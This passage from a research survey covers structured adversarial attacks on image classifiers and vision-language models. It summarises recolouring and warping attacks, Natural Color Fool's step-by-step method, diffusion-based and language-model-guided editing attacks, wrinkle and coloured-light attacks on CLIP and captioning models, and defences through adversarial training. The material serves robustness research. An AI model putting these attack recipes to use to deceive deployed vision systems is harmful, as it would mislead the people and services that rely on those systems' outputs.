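Warping gave the best result on all three datasets, though recolouring matched it on STL-10. Its gains over no augmentation were 0.08, 0.19 and 0.06 percentage points, or about 8, 19 and 5 test images. Recolouring, which had done best when models were trained from scratch, now lowered accuracy on both CIFAR datasets.

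The structured changes harmed accuracy far less than RandAugment, which lowered it by more than five points on CIFAR-100. This fits the idea that structured changes keep pictures plausible, but any gentle change might have done as little harm.

### The missing comparisons

Luo and colleagues don't directly test either half of the hypothesis. Their tables include no results for training on random warps and recolourings of the same size, which would be needed to show that the gradient helps, or on raw adversarial noise, which would be needed to show that structure helps. Kanbak and colleagues compared ManiFool with random transformations, but they used the comparison to measure invariance. Luo and colleagues did compare two ways of using the gradient, and found that aiming for a particular wrong label worked no better than lowering confidence in the right one.

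The existing methods may also be stronger than these results suggest. AutoAugment never improved on the basic augmentation by more than 0.14 points here, whereas *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2021) lists gains of 0.4 to 1.3 points from earlier work with a similar network. RandAugment lowered accuracy on both CIFAR datasets here, but in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) it raised accuracy from 90.25% to 95.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 64.82% to 74.20% on CIFAR-100, though from much lower starting points. Some gains from training on structured adversarial examples were as small as 0.04 points, so a slightly better-tuned existing method could have scored higher.

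### The cost of the operators

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that recolouring is hard to scale to large datasets because each picture needs its own matrix. The full matrix for a CIFAR-10 picture takes 38 megabytes at four bytes per number, or 1.9 terabytes for all 50,000 training pictures. Storing only two patterns per picture reduces the total to about 1.2 gigabytes, but the computer still has to find those patterns.

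Memory and computation requirements rise steeply with resolution. At STL-10's full size of 96 × 96 pixels, each matrix takes 3 gigabytes, and a standard decomposition needs about 729 times as much computation as for a CIFAR-10 picture. Warping needs fewer resources because it reuses a single matrix. Both methods also need an extra gradient for each picture they change.

### AdvProp: unstructured noise that helps

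Raw noise can improve accuracy too, if the training method keeps it from interfering with learning from ordinary pictures. In *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) traced much of the usual loss of accuracy to batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal feature by its mean and spread over the current batch of images. Adversarial and ordinary pictures produce features with different means and spreads, so values computed from a mixed batch suit neither.

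Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the others:

1. Attack a batch of ordinary pictures with PGD, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Pass the ordinary pictures through the main normalisation layers and the attacked ones through the auxiliary layers.
3. Adjust the network to lower the sum of the two losses.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers.

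The table shows how AdvProp and ordinary adversarial training on a mixture of both kinds of picture changed the ImageNet accuracy of four ResNets. The noise budget was 4/255.

| Training | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures only | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.0% | 79.3% |
| Mixture, shared normalisation | −3.2 | −1.8 | −2.0 | −1.4 |
| AdvProp | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

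These gains are modest, but all four networks improved, as did the larger EfficientNets. The accuracy of B7, the largest of the standard series, rose from 84.5% to 85.2%. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, rose from 37.7% to 44.7%.

The best noise strength depended on the size of the network. The small EfficientNet-B0 scored 77.3% without noise, 77.1% with noise of 4/255 and 77.6% with noise of 1/255. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong adversarial images, which fits Luo's conjecture. The larger B7 did best with the stronger noise. It still reached 85.1% with shared normalisation, so the separate statistics added only 0.1 points to its ordinary accuracy. This suggests that learning from unstructured noise can be useful for a large enough network.

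AdvProp also compared better with AutoAugment on the larger model. AutoAugment added 0.5 points of accuracy to both B0 and the larger B7, while AdvProp added 0.3 to B0 and 0.9 to B7. Using both methods on B7 added 1.2 points.

Generating the noise takes a lot of computation. A five-step attack requires roughly seven passes through the network for each picture instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that shortening AdvProp to 15 passes through the dataset, to match the computation used in ordinary training, severely reduced accuracy, to 66.8%. It proposes a version that requires less computation and is intended to keep the benefits.

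*Universal Pyramid Adversarial Training for Improved ViT Performance* (2023) combines AdvProp's aim with Luo's idea of structure. It describes noise built from patterns at several scales, each divided into square tiles, with all the pixels in a tile sharing one value. Coarse patterns can be stronger than fine ones, so the attacker can make larger changes without altering the picture's class.

### The worst of ten rotations and shifts

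Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml give a theoretical reason to expect no loss of accuracy from training on worst-case rotations, in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. Suppose the allowed rotations of a picture don't change how likely each label is to be correct. A classifier that answers differently for different rotations could then use its best single answer for all of them without increasing its ordinary loss. Because the answer would be the same for every rotation, its worst-case loss would equal its ordinary loss. So with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible classifier, minimising the worst-case loss also minimises the ordinary loss.

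If all the transformed versions of an image also occur naturally, every classifier that does best on ordinary images must be invariant to those transformations. This condition roughly holds for SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers in which digits appear at many angles. The theorem rules out a loss of ordinary accuracy but doesn't guarantee a gain, and it doesn't cover small training sets.

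Their experiments used a ResNet-32, rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. The table gives average ordinary accuracy over five runs, with standard errors in brackets.

| Training pictures | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard augmentation | 95.48% (0.15) | 92.11% (0.18) | 70.23% (0.18) |
| One random rotation and shift | 93.97% (0.09) | 89.93% (0.18) | 66.62% (0.37) |
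| Worst of ten | 96.03% (0.03) | 91.76% (0.23) | 68.79% (0.34) |
| Originals and worst of ten | 96.56% (0.07) | 93.44% (0.19) | 73.03% (0.13) |
| Originals and gradient search | 96.27% (0.00) | 92.19% (0.23) | 71.11% (0.37) |

Training on each original picture together with the worst of ten altered versions raised accuracy by 1.08, 1.33 and 2.80 points. Each gain is at least five standard errors, so these results are much stronger evidence than Luo's. The comparison still somewhat favours mixed training, because it uses two versions of each picture at every step. To offset this, Yang and colleagues also tried larger batches for standard training and reported the better result. The standard network was also less accurate than Luo's, which left more room for improvement.

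The second and third rows supply the comparison missing from Luo's experiments. Choosing the hardest of ten transformations instead of a random one raised accuracy by about two points on every dataset. Engstrom and colleagues found the same pattern on ImageNet, where training on random transformations lowered accuracy by ten points but training on the hardest of ten didn't lower it. Hard cases can therefore be better training material than random ones from the same family. But finding them didn't require the gradient, and on all three datasets the mixture with a five-step gradient search did worse than the mixture with the hardest of ten.

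When Yang and colleagues trained on the worst of ten, their penalty on inconsistent predictions raised ordinary accuracy on SVHN to between 96.1% and 96.5%, depending on the penalty's form. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy to about 90%, although it made both networks more robust to rotations and shifts.

### How hard should a training picture be?

Recent research has moved from changing existing pictures to generating new ones that are hard for the classifier. Askari-Hemmat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice*, trained classifiers entirely on pictures from a diffusion model. Whenever accuracy stopped improving, they generated more pictures, using a gradient to steer the diffusion model towards pictures for which the classifier's predictions were most uncertain. They measured uncertainty by entropy, −Σ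 p log p, where p is the probability the classifier gave each class.

On ImageNet, training on 640,000 pictures made this way gave higher accuracy than training on 13 million generated without steering. The steered pictures of school buses tended to have odd colours early in training and unusual shapes and viewpoints later, which suggests that the network learned to cope with changes of colour first. Each steered picture took 1.82 times as long to generate as an unsteered one. The best classifier trained on generated pictures reached 55.1% accuracy on real images, compared with 82.6% for one trained on photographs.

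Accuracy fell when the steering was too strong, probably because it produced harmful outliers. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports a related problem in adversarial training, where networks fit hard examples only by memorising them. Removing those examples improved robustness.

Researchers disagree about which pictures to vary most. *On-the-Fly Data Augmentation via Gradient-Guided and Sample-Aware Influence Estimation* (2025) recommends stronger changes for easy pictures and gentler ones for difficult pictures, so that the difficult ones stay recognisable. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) instead concentrates on pictures the network is slow to learn. Making synthetic versions of about 65% of ImageNet gave larger gains than making them for the whole dataset.

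Random augmentation may also work better than Luo and colleagues assumed. In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) argue that some random changes conflict, so learning from one makes the network forget what it learned from another. When they reduced this forgetting, random augmentation performed strongly on unfamiliar kinds of image, without a compute-heavy search for hard cases.

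*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) compares gradient search with random search, using the same 18 operations. The task was to train on pictures that their owners had altered to stop models from learning from them. Gradient search found more effective augmentations in some tests, but random search did better against two of the protection methods. The gradient-trained policy had adapted too closely to the weaknesses of the model used to find it.

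## Do these images fool models the attacker cannot inspect?

Most of the attacks described so far use the target's gradients. An attacker who can't inspect the target can make an image that fools a different model and hope it fools the target too, or can send altered images to the target and learn from its answers. Both approaches work with structured changes. Natural Color Fool, a recolouring attack, raised the average error rate of eight networks from 11% to 57% without access to them, although well-designed noise attacks transfer better between models. A 2026 attack that edits pictures according to written instructions fooled eight classifiers on 78% to 98% of pictures, with at most 100 queries per picture.

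### Borrowing a model or querying the target

In a transfer attack, the attacker computes an adversarial image against a substitute model whose parameters are known, then shows that image to the target. In a query attack, the attacker sends altered images to the target itself and uses the returned labels or confidence scores to choose the next one. Hosseini and Poovendran's random trials of hue and saturation are a simple query attack. Transfer attacks need no trial runs on the target, but the attacker can't tell in advance whether an image will work. Queries show whether it does, but a service can limit them or charge for them.

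Published transfer rates are hard to compare because they depend on the substitute model, the target model and the size of the change. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* and concluded that there is no standard way to evaluate transfer attacks, which may have biased earlier assessments.

### Why a large change might transfer

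A change that follows the substitute's gradient usually has a lower cosine with the target's gradient than one that follows the target's own gradient. To a first approximation, it can still raise the loss as much if it is proportionally longer. On a 224 × 224 picture, noise of 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6, while a recolouring that moves every value by 0.1 has a length of about 39, so the recolouring can have a cosine about six times lower and raise the loss as much.

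Two other reasons are plausible. Networks trained on the same photographs may learn the same regularities, such as that egrets are white, so an unusual colour could mislead all of them. And an attacker who can adjust only a few parameters can do little to exploit the peculiarities of one substitute model.

Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues claimed in 2019 that large, unrestricted changes transfer better than small norm-bounded ones and survive denoising better. *Natural Color Fool* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) argued that earlier colour attacks still transferred poorly because they limited colour changes too much. For example, ReColorAdv allows only small shifts, and cAdv keeps some regions close to their original colours.

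### Natural Color Fool

Yuan and colleagues took their colours from ADE20K, a collection of scenes in which every region has a label such as "car" or "mountain". For each of its 150 classes, they stored 20 colour distributions from real objects. The attack then works as follows:

1. Divide the picture into regions with a segmentation network, and draw one stored distribution at random for each region's class.
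2. Combine these distributions, weighted by the area of each region, into a target distribution for the whole picture.
3. Replace each colour p with T(p − μ) + μ′, where μ is the picture's average colour and μ′ the target's. The 3 × 3 matrix T makes the spread of colours match the target's too.
4. Try 50 random targets, and keep the one that most favours a wrong label on the substitute.
5. Adjust the entries of T by up to 0.2 each, using 15 gradient steps on the substitute.
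6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 ten times, and keep the best picture.

The formula applies the same T to every pixel, so a region only approximately takes on the colours drawn for it. The final recolouring has just 12 parameters, nine in T and three in μ′.

The table shows how often each network misclassified 1,000 ImageNet-type pictures that had been altered to fool ResNet-18. The figures include pictures the network misclassified before they were altered. The last column is the average for eight target networks, including the three shown.

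| Attack | ResNet-18 (substitute) | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S (transformer) | Eight targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 11% | 8% | 6% | 11% |
| Hue and saturation | 93% | 47% | 37% | 22% | 38% |
| ReColorAdv | 99% | 40% | 38% | 17% | 35% |
| cAdv | 100% | 41% | 41% | 30% | 41% |
| ColorFool | 93% | 28% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Natural Color Fool | 93% | 72% | 67% | 33% | 57% |

Natural Color Fool transferred best to all three targets shown, although it was no better than the others against the substitute. Generating the images against three networks at once improved the attack further, raising ResNet-50's error rate to 72%.

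Much of the effect doesn't depend on the substitute. In a test with Inception-v3 as the substitute, the eight targets misclassified 11% of untouched pictures on average and 26% of pictures with randomly drawn realistic colours. Choosing the most damaging colours on the substitute raised this to 34%, and the full attack raised it to 47%. Random colours therefore accounted for about two fifths of the total increase.

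Yuan and colleagues also tested defended networks. Changing the pictures to greyscale cut VGG-19's error rate under attack from 58% to 38%, though it misclassified 27% of greyscale pictures even without an attack. JPEG compression raised the error rate under attack to 63%. Yuan and colleagues describe such defences as boosting the attack, but compression also raised VGG-19's error rate on untouched pictures from 11% to 17%, so it probably just made every picture harder to classify. The attack raised one noise-trained network's error rate from 20% to 60%, the same 40-point rise as for an ordinary ResNet-50.

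### Against noise designed to transfer

Yuan and colleagues compared their attack only with other colour attacks. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduced DiffAttack, also included five norm-bounded attacks designed to transfer in its comparison. These use techniques such as momentum, or averaging gradients over altered copies of the picture, to make the noise less specific to the substitute. The table shows the average accuracy of ten other networks under each attack, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. Their average accuracy without an attack was about 89%. PerC-AL is a colour attack that keeps the visible colour difference small.

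| Substitute | Natural Color Fool | Best of five noise attacks | PerC-AL | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 57.8% | 40.9% | 86.8% | 39.2% |
| VGG-19 | 59.7% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 38.2% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 58.6% | 49.9% | 87.7% | 40.5% |
| Inception-v3 | 66.2% | 58.4% | 89.4% | 65.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.5% | 20.5% | 85.6% | 22.2% |
| Swin-B | 56.3% | 40.6% | 87.6% | 38.8% |

The best noise attack beat Natural Color Fool with every substitute model, by 8 to 33 percentage points, so a large, structured change doesn't necessarily transfer better than noise. But the size of a colour change seems to matter, since PerC-AL's faint recolourings hardly transferred. The noise in these tests was also easy to see, according to the paper.

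Natural Color Fool did better against defences. With Inception-v3 as the substitute, it lowered accuracy on four of eight defended targets more than any of the five noise attacks did. The accuracy of one of these targets, which used randomised smoothing, fell to 29.0%, compared with 37.1% under the best noise attack. Many of these defences are designed to counter noise, so they may be less suited to a smooth change of colour. Kouni and colleagues' Gabor-based perturbations, which are also structured, transferred better than ordinary noise, although they may have been larger.

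### How it has fared since

In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues still called Natural Color Fool one of the leading colour attacks, especially for transfer, although participants in their study easily noticed its changes. Attacks that use diffusion models have overtaken it. *Content-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents one called ACA, and *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents another called APA. APA first trains a diffusion model to reproduce the original picture faithfully, then searches for a version that fools the substitute model.

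The table gives average success rates on networks other than the substitute. The 2025 figures come from Jiang and colleagues and include pictures the networks already got wrong, about 7% on average. The 2026 figures come from *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* and seem to leave such pictures out.

| Attack | 2025: four substitutes | 2026: three substitutes |
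|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation | 35.6% | – |
| ColorFool | 19.7% | 25.6% |
| Natural Color Fool | 39.6% | 33.8% |
| DiffAttack | – | 60.7% |
| ACA | 57.4% | 61.0% |
| APA, strongest version | 81.8% | – |

Natural Color Fool was the best attack without a diffusion model in both tests. It led the two-number hue and saturation attack by about 15 points in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, but by only four in the 2025 test.

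The diffusion attacks, APA and ACA, also change the picture more than Natural Color Fool does. With ResNet-50 as the substitute, the average structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was 0.83 for Natural Color Fool, 0.69 for APA and 0.61 for ACA. People might therefore also label some of ACA's successful images differently from the originals.

### Searching edits described in words

Song, Go and Jung's Adversarial Scenario Attack, introduced in the same September 2026 paper, does not need a substitute model. It searches over three kinds of instructions for an image editor: changes to the background, to the weather and atmosphere, and to surface material or colour.

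In each round, a multimodal language model, which can interpret pictures as well as text, receives the picture, its label and the results so far. It writes one instruction of each kind, and the editor applies each one separately. The attack scores each edited picture by subtracting the target classifier's confidence in the correct label from its highest confidence in any wrong label. The next round refines the highest-scoring instruction and avoids the features of the others. The attack also combines instructions, keeping a combination only if it raises the score. It stops when it finds an acceptable picture that fools the classifier, or after 100 queries.

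The same language model checks whether each edited picture is acceptable. It compares the original and edited versions side by side, using a description of the original and the requested edit. It checks that the main subject is still the same, that the result is plausible and that nothing else has changed much. If it rejects a picture, the reason for the rejection guides the next round. Song, Go and Jung also count an attack as a failure if the classifier predicts another ImageNet class named in the instruction, because the edited picture may really contain that object.

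The table compares the attack with the best of four earlier query attacks under the same limit. The query averages cover only successful attacks. Vision Mamba and MambaVision use state-space models, which read a picture as a sequence and carry a running summary from one part to the next.

| Classifier | Type | Success rate | Average queries | Best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | 94.1% | 9.1 | 82.6% |
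| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 87.2% | 13.8 | 49.4% |
| Swin-Base | Transformer | 89.3% | 12.8 | 23.9% |
| DeiT-Base | Transformer | 88.0% | 11.7 | 26.6% |
| Vision Mamba-Small | State-space | 90.9% | 11.2 | 32.1% |
| MambaVision-Base | State-space | 77.9% | 14.5 | 20.9% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | Convolutional, noise-trained | 95.9% | 7.8 | 44.3% |
| Inception-v3 | Convolutional, noise-trained | 97.7% | 6.1 | 52.8% |

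The network's design made little difference, except that MambaVision was somewhat harder to fool. The two noise-trained networks were the easiest to fool, but they are also old designs, so noise training may not be the reason. The earlier attacks had less freedom, because most of them limit how far each pixel can change.

The edited pictures also fooled other networks, 51.8% of the time on average. ACA and DiffAttack did so more often, but the edits kept more of the original image than ACA did. On a similarity score based on a neural network's features, where 1 means identical, the edited pictures scored about 0.79, compared with 0.52 for ACA and 0.95 for Natural Color Fool.

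The instructions can be reused to some extent. Song, Go and Jung applied the ones that had fooled Swin, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. Eleven networks misclassified 43.4% of the resulting images on average, compared with 31.1% when the language model had written instructions without the guided search. Both figures include photographs the networks would have got wrong anyway. ResNet-50's error rate, for example, was 49.5%, but it misclassifies about a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs.

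### A family without fixed limits

A hue shift of 30 degrees is the same operation on every picture, and anyone can check whether a recoloured picture results from one. An instruction to add fog has no such exact meaning, because the result depends on the picture, the editor and its random settings. The editor may also alter the main subject, even if the instruction doesn't mention it. The transformation family is then whatever this editor produces from permitted instructions, minus whatever the language model rejects.

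Several tools used for other structured attacks work less well when edits are described in words. Words have no natural unit of size, so there is no clear way to limit how large an edit can be. There is also no short list of parameters to cover with a grid, and the certificates described earlier require a family of edits with exact limits. A combined edit can change the background, lighting and surface at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused the error.

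Whether an edited picture keeps its original label also becomes a matter of judgement. The model that checks this can make mistakes, and here it checks edits that it wrote. Surface changes are the riskiest, as in the tomato example. A test with people would show how many of the successful pictures still fit their original label.

### Wrinkles and coloured light against vision-language models

Vision-language models connect pictures with text. CLIP, the best-known one, turns a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into two lists of numbers, which are close together when the picture matches the phrase. It can therefore classify pictures into any set of classes described in words. Other vision-language models pass the output of an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model that writes captions or answers questions.

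Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *When Surfaces Lie*, attacked such models with warps that resemble wrinkled cloth or paper. They add up ripples of three sizes, which spread from random centres and fade with distance, to get a height z at each point (u, v) of the picture. Each pixel then takes its content from a place displaced by

(γ₁ ∂z/∂u, γ₂ ∂z/∂v)

where γ₁ and γ₂ set the strength. The displacement is therefore greatest where the imagined surface is steepest. The attack also shades the picture according to height. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the best candidates, chooses the parameters using up to 350 trials per picture.

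In *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead added a half-transparent triangle of coloured light. Nine numbers set its position, size, shape and colour, and it covers at most about 5% of a square picture. Their genetic algorithm could make up to 10,000 trials per picture.

Both teams used 300 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and the same four versions of CLIP. The table gives classification accuracy over all the photographs.

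| Model | Unaltered | Wrinkles | Coloured light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 43% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 58% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 66% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 42% | 11% |

Light did more damage than wrinkles, but its search was also allowed nearly 30 times as many trials.

The researchers then showed the altered pictures to six models that write text. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, scored how well their captions matched the pictures and whether their answers to questions were correct. All scores are out of 100.

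| Model | Captions: unaltered | Wrinkles | Light | Answers: unaltered | Wrinkles | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 68 | 45 | 24 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 53.2 | 56.3 | 64 | 40 | 26 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 30.2 | 41.7 | 45 | 14 | 3 |
| BLIP-2, CLIP encoder | 75.1 | 58.2 | 53.9 | 63 | 32 | 6 |
| BLIP-2, EVA-CLIP encoder | 75.0 | 57.1 | 49.9 | 54 | 28 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 56.6 | 59.4 | 68 | 41 | 15 |

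The images clearly transfer from classification to other tasks. This result is weaker evidence that they transfer between unrelated models, because both teams computed them against the type of image encoder that the text-writing model uses.

The changes are also more conspicuous than the word "wrinkle" suggests. The shading can dim the darkest areas to 40–80% of their original brightness, so the warp may not be the only cause of the errors. GPT-4o rated the wrinkled pictures between 2.3 and 2.7 for naturalness, compared with 3.65 for the originals. The triangle of light creates a different problem because it can look like an object. Under this attack, one model described a tyre as a pink umbrella and another mistook a swan for a kite. Umbrellas and kites can look like coloured triangles, so some of these errors may be reasonable readings of an altered scene.

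Zhao and colleagues also used a torch and coloured plastic to project the triangles onto real objects, and filmed the results. All the types of model were fooled in some frames. OpenAI's CLIP was the weakest of the four in the digital test but among the more resistant here, so digital results may be a poor guide to how models compare under real light.

### An audit of natural variation

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested 22 vision-language models on pictures that are difficult because of their content. They included ordinary CLIP, six noise-trained versions known as robust CLIP, and SigLIP2, a newer model trained with a different loss. The tests covered classification, answering questions and segmentation. They used three kinds of difficult picture:

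- photographs with misleading text on or in them, such as the word "dog" on a picture of a cat
- the photographs in ImageNet-A
- generated pictures of ten kinds of animal in unusual colours, poses or weather, with descriptions selected to cause errors

CLIP classified only 38.25% of the generated animals correctly. Robust CLIP scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on real photographs with misleading labels, both worse than ordinary CLIP. This fits the earlier finding that noise training can make networks more sensitive to large changes of colour or geometry. SigLIP2 was the most robust overall in all three tasks. Jia and colleagues suggest more varied training data may explain this, but didn't test it. In the question-answering test, SigLIP2 was also paired with a different language model from CLIP's, which could account for part of its lead.

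The audit measures more than robustness to structured perturbations. None of its pictures comes from searching a fixed family of changes to one original, and the generated animals are new pictures. The audit shows that unusual colours, poses and settings can cause errors, but not how much each contributes.

### How current are the tested models?

The text-writing models in the wrinkle and lighting studies date from 2023 and early 2024 and have 3 to 7 billion parameters. The most recent model family in the audit is SigLIP2, from 2025. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. Those models are far more capable than LLaVA or BLIP-2, but we can't tell from these results whether wrinkles or coloured light would fool them.

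## What do the failures show about what classifiers have learned?

There are three main explanations for why structured changes fool classifiers. A network may never have learned that its label should stay the same under the transformation. Its output may be so close to linear in the pixel values that almost any sizeable family of changes includes one that fools it. Or it may rely on real but incomplete cues, so a change moves the picture towards another class, as when a warp made a rugby ball look like a baseball.

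All three explanations could be true of one network, but they lead to different predictions. If the invariance is missing, even a shift chosen without a search should sometimes change the label. If near-linearity is the cause, the size and dimension of a family of transformations should matter more than which transformations it contains. If the cues are incomplete, the errors should become rarer as the network gets better at its ordinary task.

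### Shifts of one pixel

In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six convolutional networks on one-pixel shifts of 1,000 random ImageNet photographs. In one test, they cropped a square from each photograph and then another square one pixel further along the diagonal. In a second test, they shrank each photograph to 100 pixels on its shorter side, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel.

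Azulay and Weiss found that moving the crop changed the label predicted by VGG16 and ResNet-50 for 5% to 14% of photographs, and moving the small picture changed it for 11% to 29%. People can't see either shift. Azulay and Weiss did not search for a harmful shift for each picture, so these rates measure ordinary instability, not the effect of an attack.

The result is surprising because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. When an object moves, the filters' responses should move with it, and their average over the whole picture should stay the same. But most networks also subsample, for example by keeping only every second response. If a filter responds only when an ear is exactly at its centre, this subsampling keeps the response when the ear is at an even position and discards it when the ear is at an odd one.

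According to the sampling theorem from signal processing, avoiding this requires samples at least twice as frequent as the fastest variation in the signal. Azulay and Weiss prove that if the responses meet this condition, their average doesn't change when the picture shifts.

Blurring the responses before subsampling removes the fast variation, but the network's next nonlinear step can bring it back. Suppose a row of seven responses contains a single 1, in either the fourth or the third place. Blurring with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 in the first case and 1, 6, 1, 0 in the second. Both add up to 8, so the shift hasn't changed the total. If the network then subtracts 5 from each value and sets negative results to zero, the totals are 0 and 1. (The paper's table gives 6 for the second total, because it leaves out the subtraction.)

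Networks with built-in blurring still changed their label about 15% of the time when the small picture moved by one pixel. A small CIFAR-10 network with no subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts, and its accuracy of about 80% matched that of a similar network with subsampling. Leaving out subsampling takes too much computation for large pictures.

Azulay and Weiss argue that training on random crops taught the networks to ignore shifts only in pictures like those in the training set. Photographers tend to centre their subjects. Nearly all of ImageNet's Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the face in the middle. A one-pixel shift of the crop almost never changed the label when a test photograph closely resembled training photographs, but it changed the label nearly 30% of the time for the least typical photographs.

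This is good evidence that the networks never learned the invariance in general. Networks are also less confident about unusual pictures, so a smaller change in the scores can switch the label. But the average change in the top class's probability was also larger for unusual pictures, so narrow margins between classes aren't the whole explanation.

### Do larger models learn the invariance?

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested newer models, including OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP) and DINOv2 (trained on a very large collection of unlabelled pictures). They also tested AFC, a convolutional network designed to be invariant to cyclic shifts. The shifts in their tests instead imitated a small turn of the camera, so part of the scene left the picture at one edge and new content entered at the other.

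This time they searched for the worst shift of each size. The table shows how often the network's output stayed the same on 1,000 ImageNet pictures. In the last column, the output is the most similar of 1,300 pictures in the same class, as measured by the network's features.

| Network | Same label, 1 pixel | Same label, 9 pixels | Same nearest picture, 1 pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.5% | 69.8% | 46.3% |
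| OpenCLIP | 85.4% | 65.3% | 57.0% |
| DINOv2 | 93.5% | 84.2% | 62.4% |
| AFC | 97.3% | 87.7% | 89.8% |

Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift can change the representation of about 40% of pictures in the best models. The labels were much more stable. The last column probably overstates the instability, because when several pictures are almost equally similar, a tiny difference in the features can change which one is nearest. Even so, neither training on huge collections nor a design that guarantees invariance to cyclic shifts had made the models fully invariant.

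One way to make a classifier less sensitive to small shifts is to choose the crop consistently. A fixed rule scores every possible crop of the picture, and the network classifies only the highest-scoring one. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest. With one such rule, DINOv2 kept the same label under every one-pixel shift for 98.7% of pictures, while its accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

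### Position encodings in vision transformers

Another source of sensitivity to shifts in vision transformers is the position encoding, a signal added to each patch of the picture to mark its location. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) points out that these encodings also make exact invariance to rotation hard to achieve, and aims instead for encodings that change only slightly under small rotations.

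Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, measured the effect of position encodings in a small version of the alias-free transformer, which normally has none. They kept the encodings throughout training in one copy and gradually reduced them to zero in another. The table gives ImageNet accuracy, averaged over two runs, before and after random cyclic shifts.

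| Network | Unshifted | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 70.5% | 68.8% |
| Alias-free, no encodings | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Alias-free, encodings kept | 71.4% | 70.3% |
| Alias-free, encodings faded out | 71.1% | 71.1% |

Keeping the position encodings slightly improved accuracy on unshifted pictures but made the network sensitive to shifts. Fading them out preserved more than half of the improvement and restored the network's invariance to shifts. But when Michaeli and colleagues searched for harmful shifts that moved the crop, the alias-free versions differed much less. Position encodings therefore explain little of the remaining sensitivity to the kind of shift a moving camera produces.

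Position encodings don't seem to explain failures under rotation either. *What DINO saw* (2026) reports how well DINOv2's features could divide pictures into labelled regions, scored by overlap with the correct regions. The score was 0.76 for ordinary pictures and for cyclic shifts, but 0.46 after a quarter turn. A version without position encodings also scored 0.76 on ordinary and shifted pictures, and 0.44 after a quarter turn. The scores probably fall because most training photographs are upright, so the content of a turned patch is unlike most of what the model was trained on.

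Removing position encodings can also do harm. In *SEIS* (2026), deleting them from a trained transformer made its internal features respond less consistently to transformations, lowering the consistency score from 0.56 to 0.47. *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers* (Mannes, 2026) compared transformers trained with and without them. Under heavy JPEG compression, the networks without encodings lost about 66% of their accuracy, while those with encodings lost 30% to 43%. Mannes didn't test shifts or adversarial changes.

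### How much does near-linearity explain?

The best evidence for near-linearity is the square-root law of Fawzi and colleagues. The law assumes that class boundaries are nearly flat, and it closely predicted how large a perturbation an attacker needs in a random subspace. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that tiny effects add up over many pixels also supports near-linearity.

Near-linearity explains failures caused by noise better than those caused by a one-pixel shift. In the 299-pixel picture of the sea, moving the horizon by one pixel changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 18. A change of that size in a random direction would typically affect a linear score only as much as a change of 0.035 along the gradient. Photographs have many more edges, so shifting one by a pixel could have an effect several times larger, and near-linearity may contribute to some of the failures.

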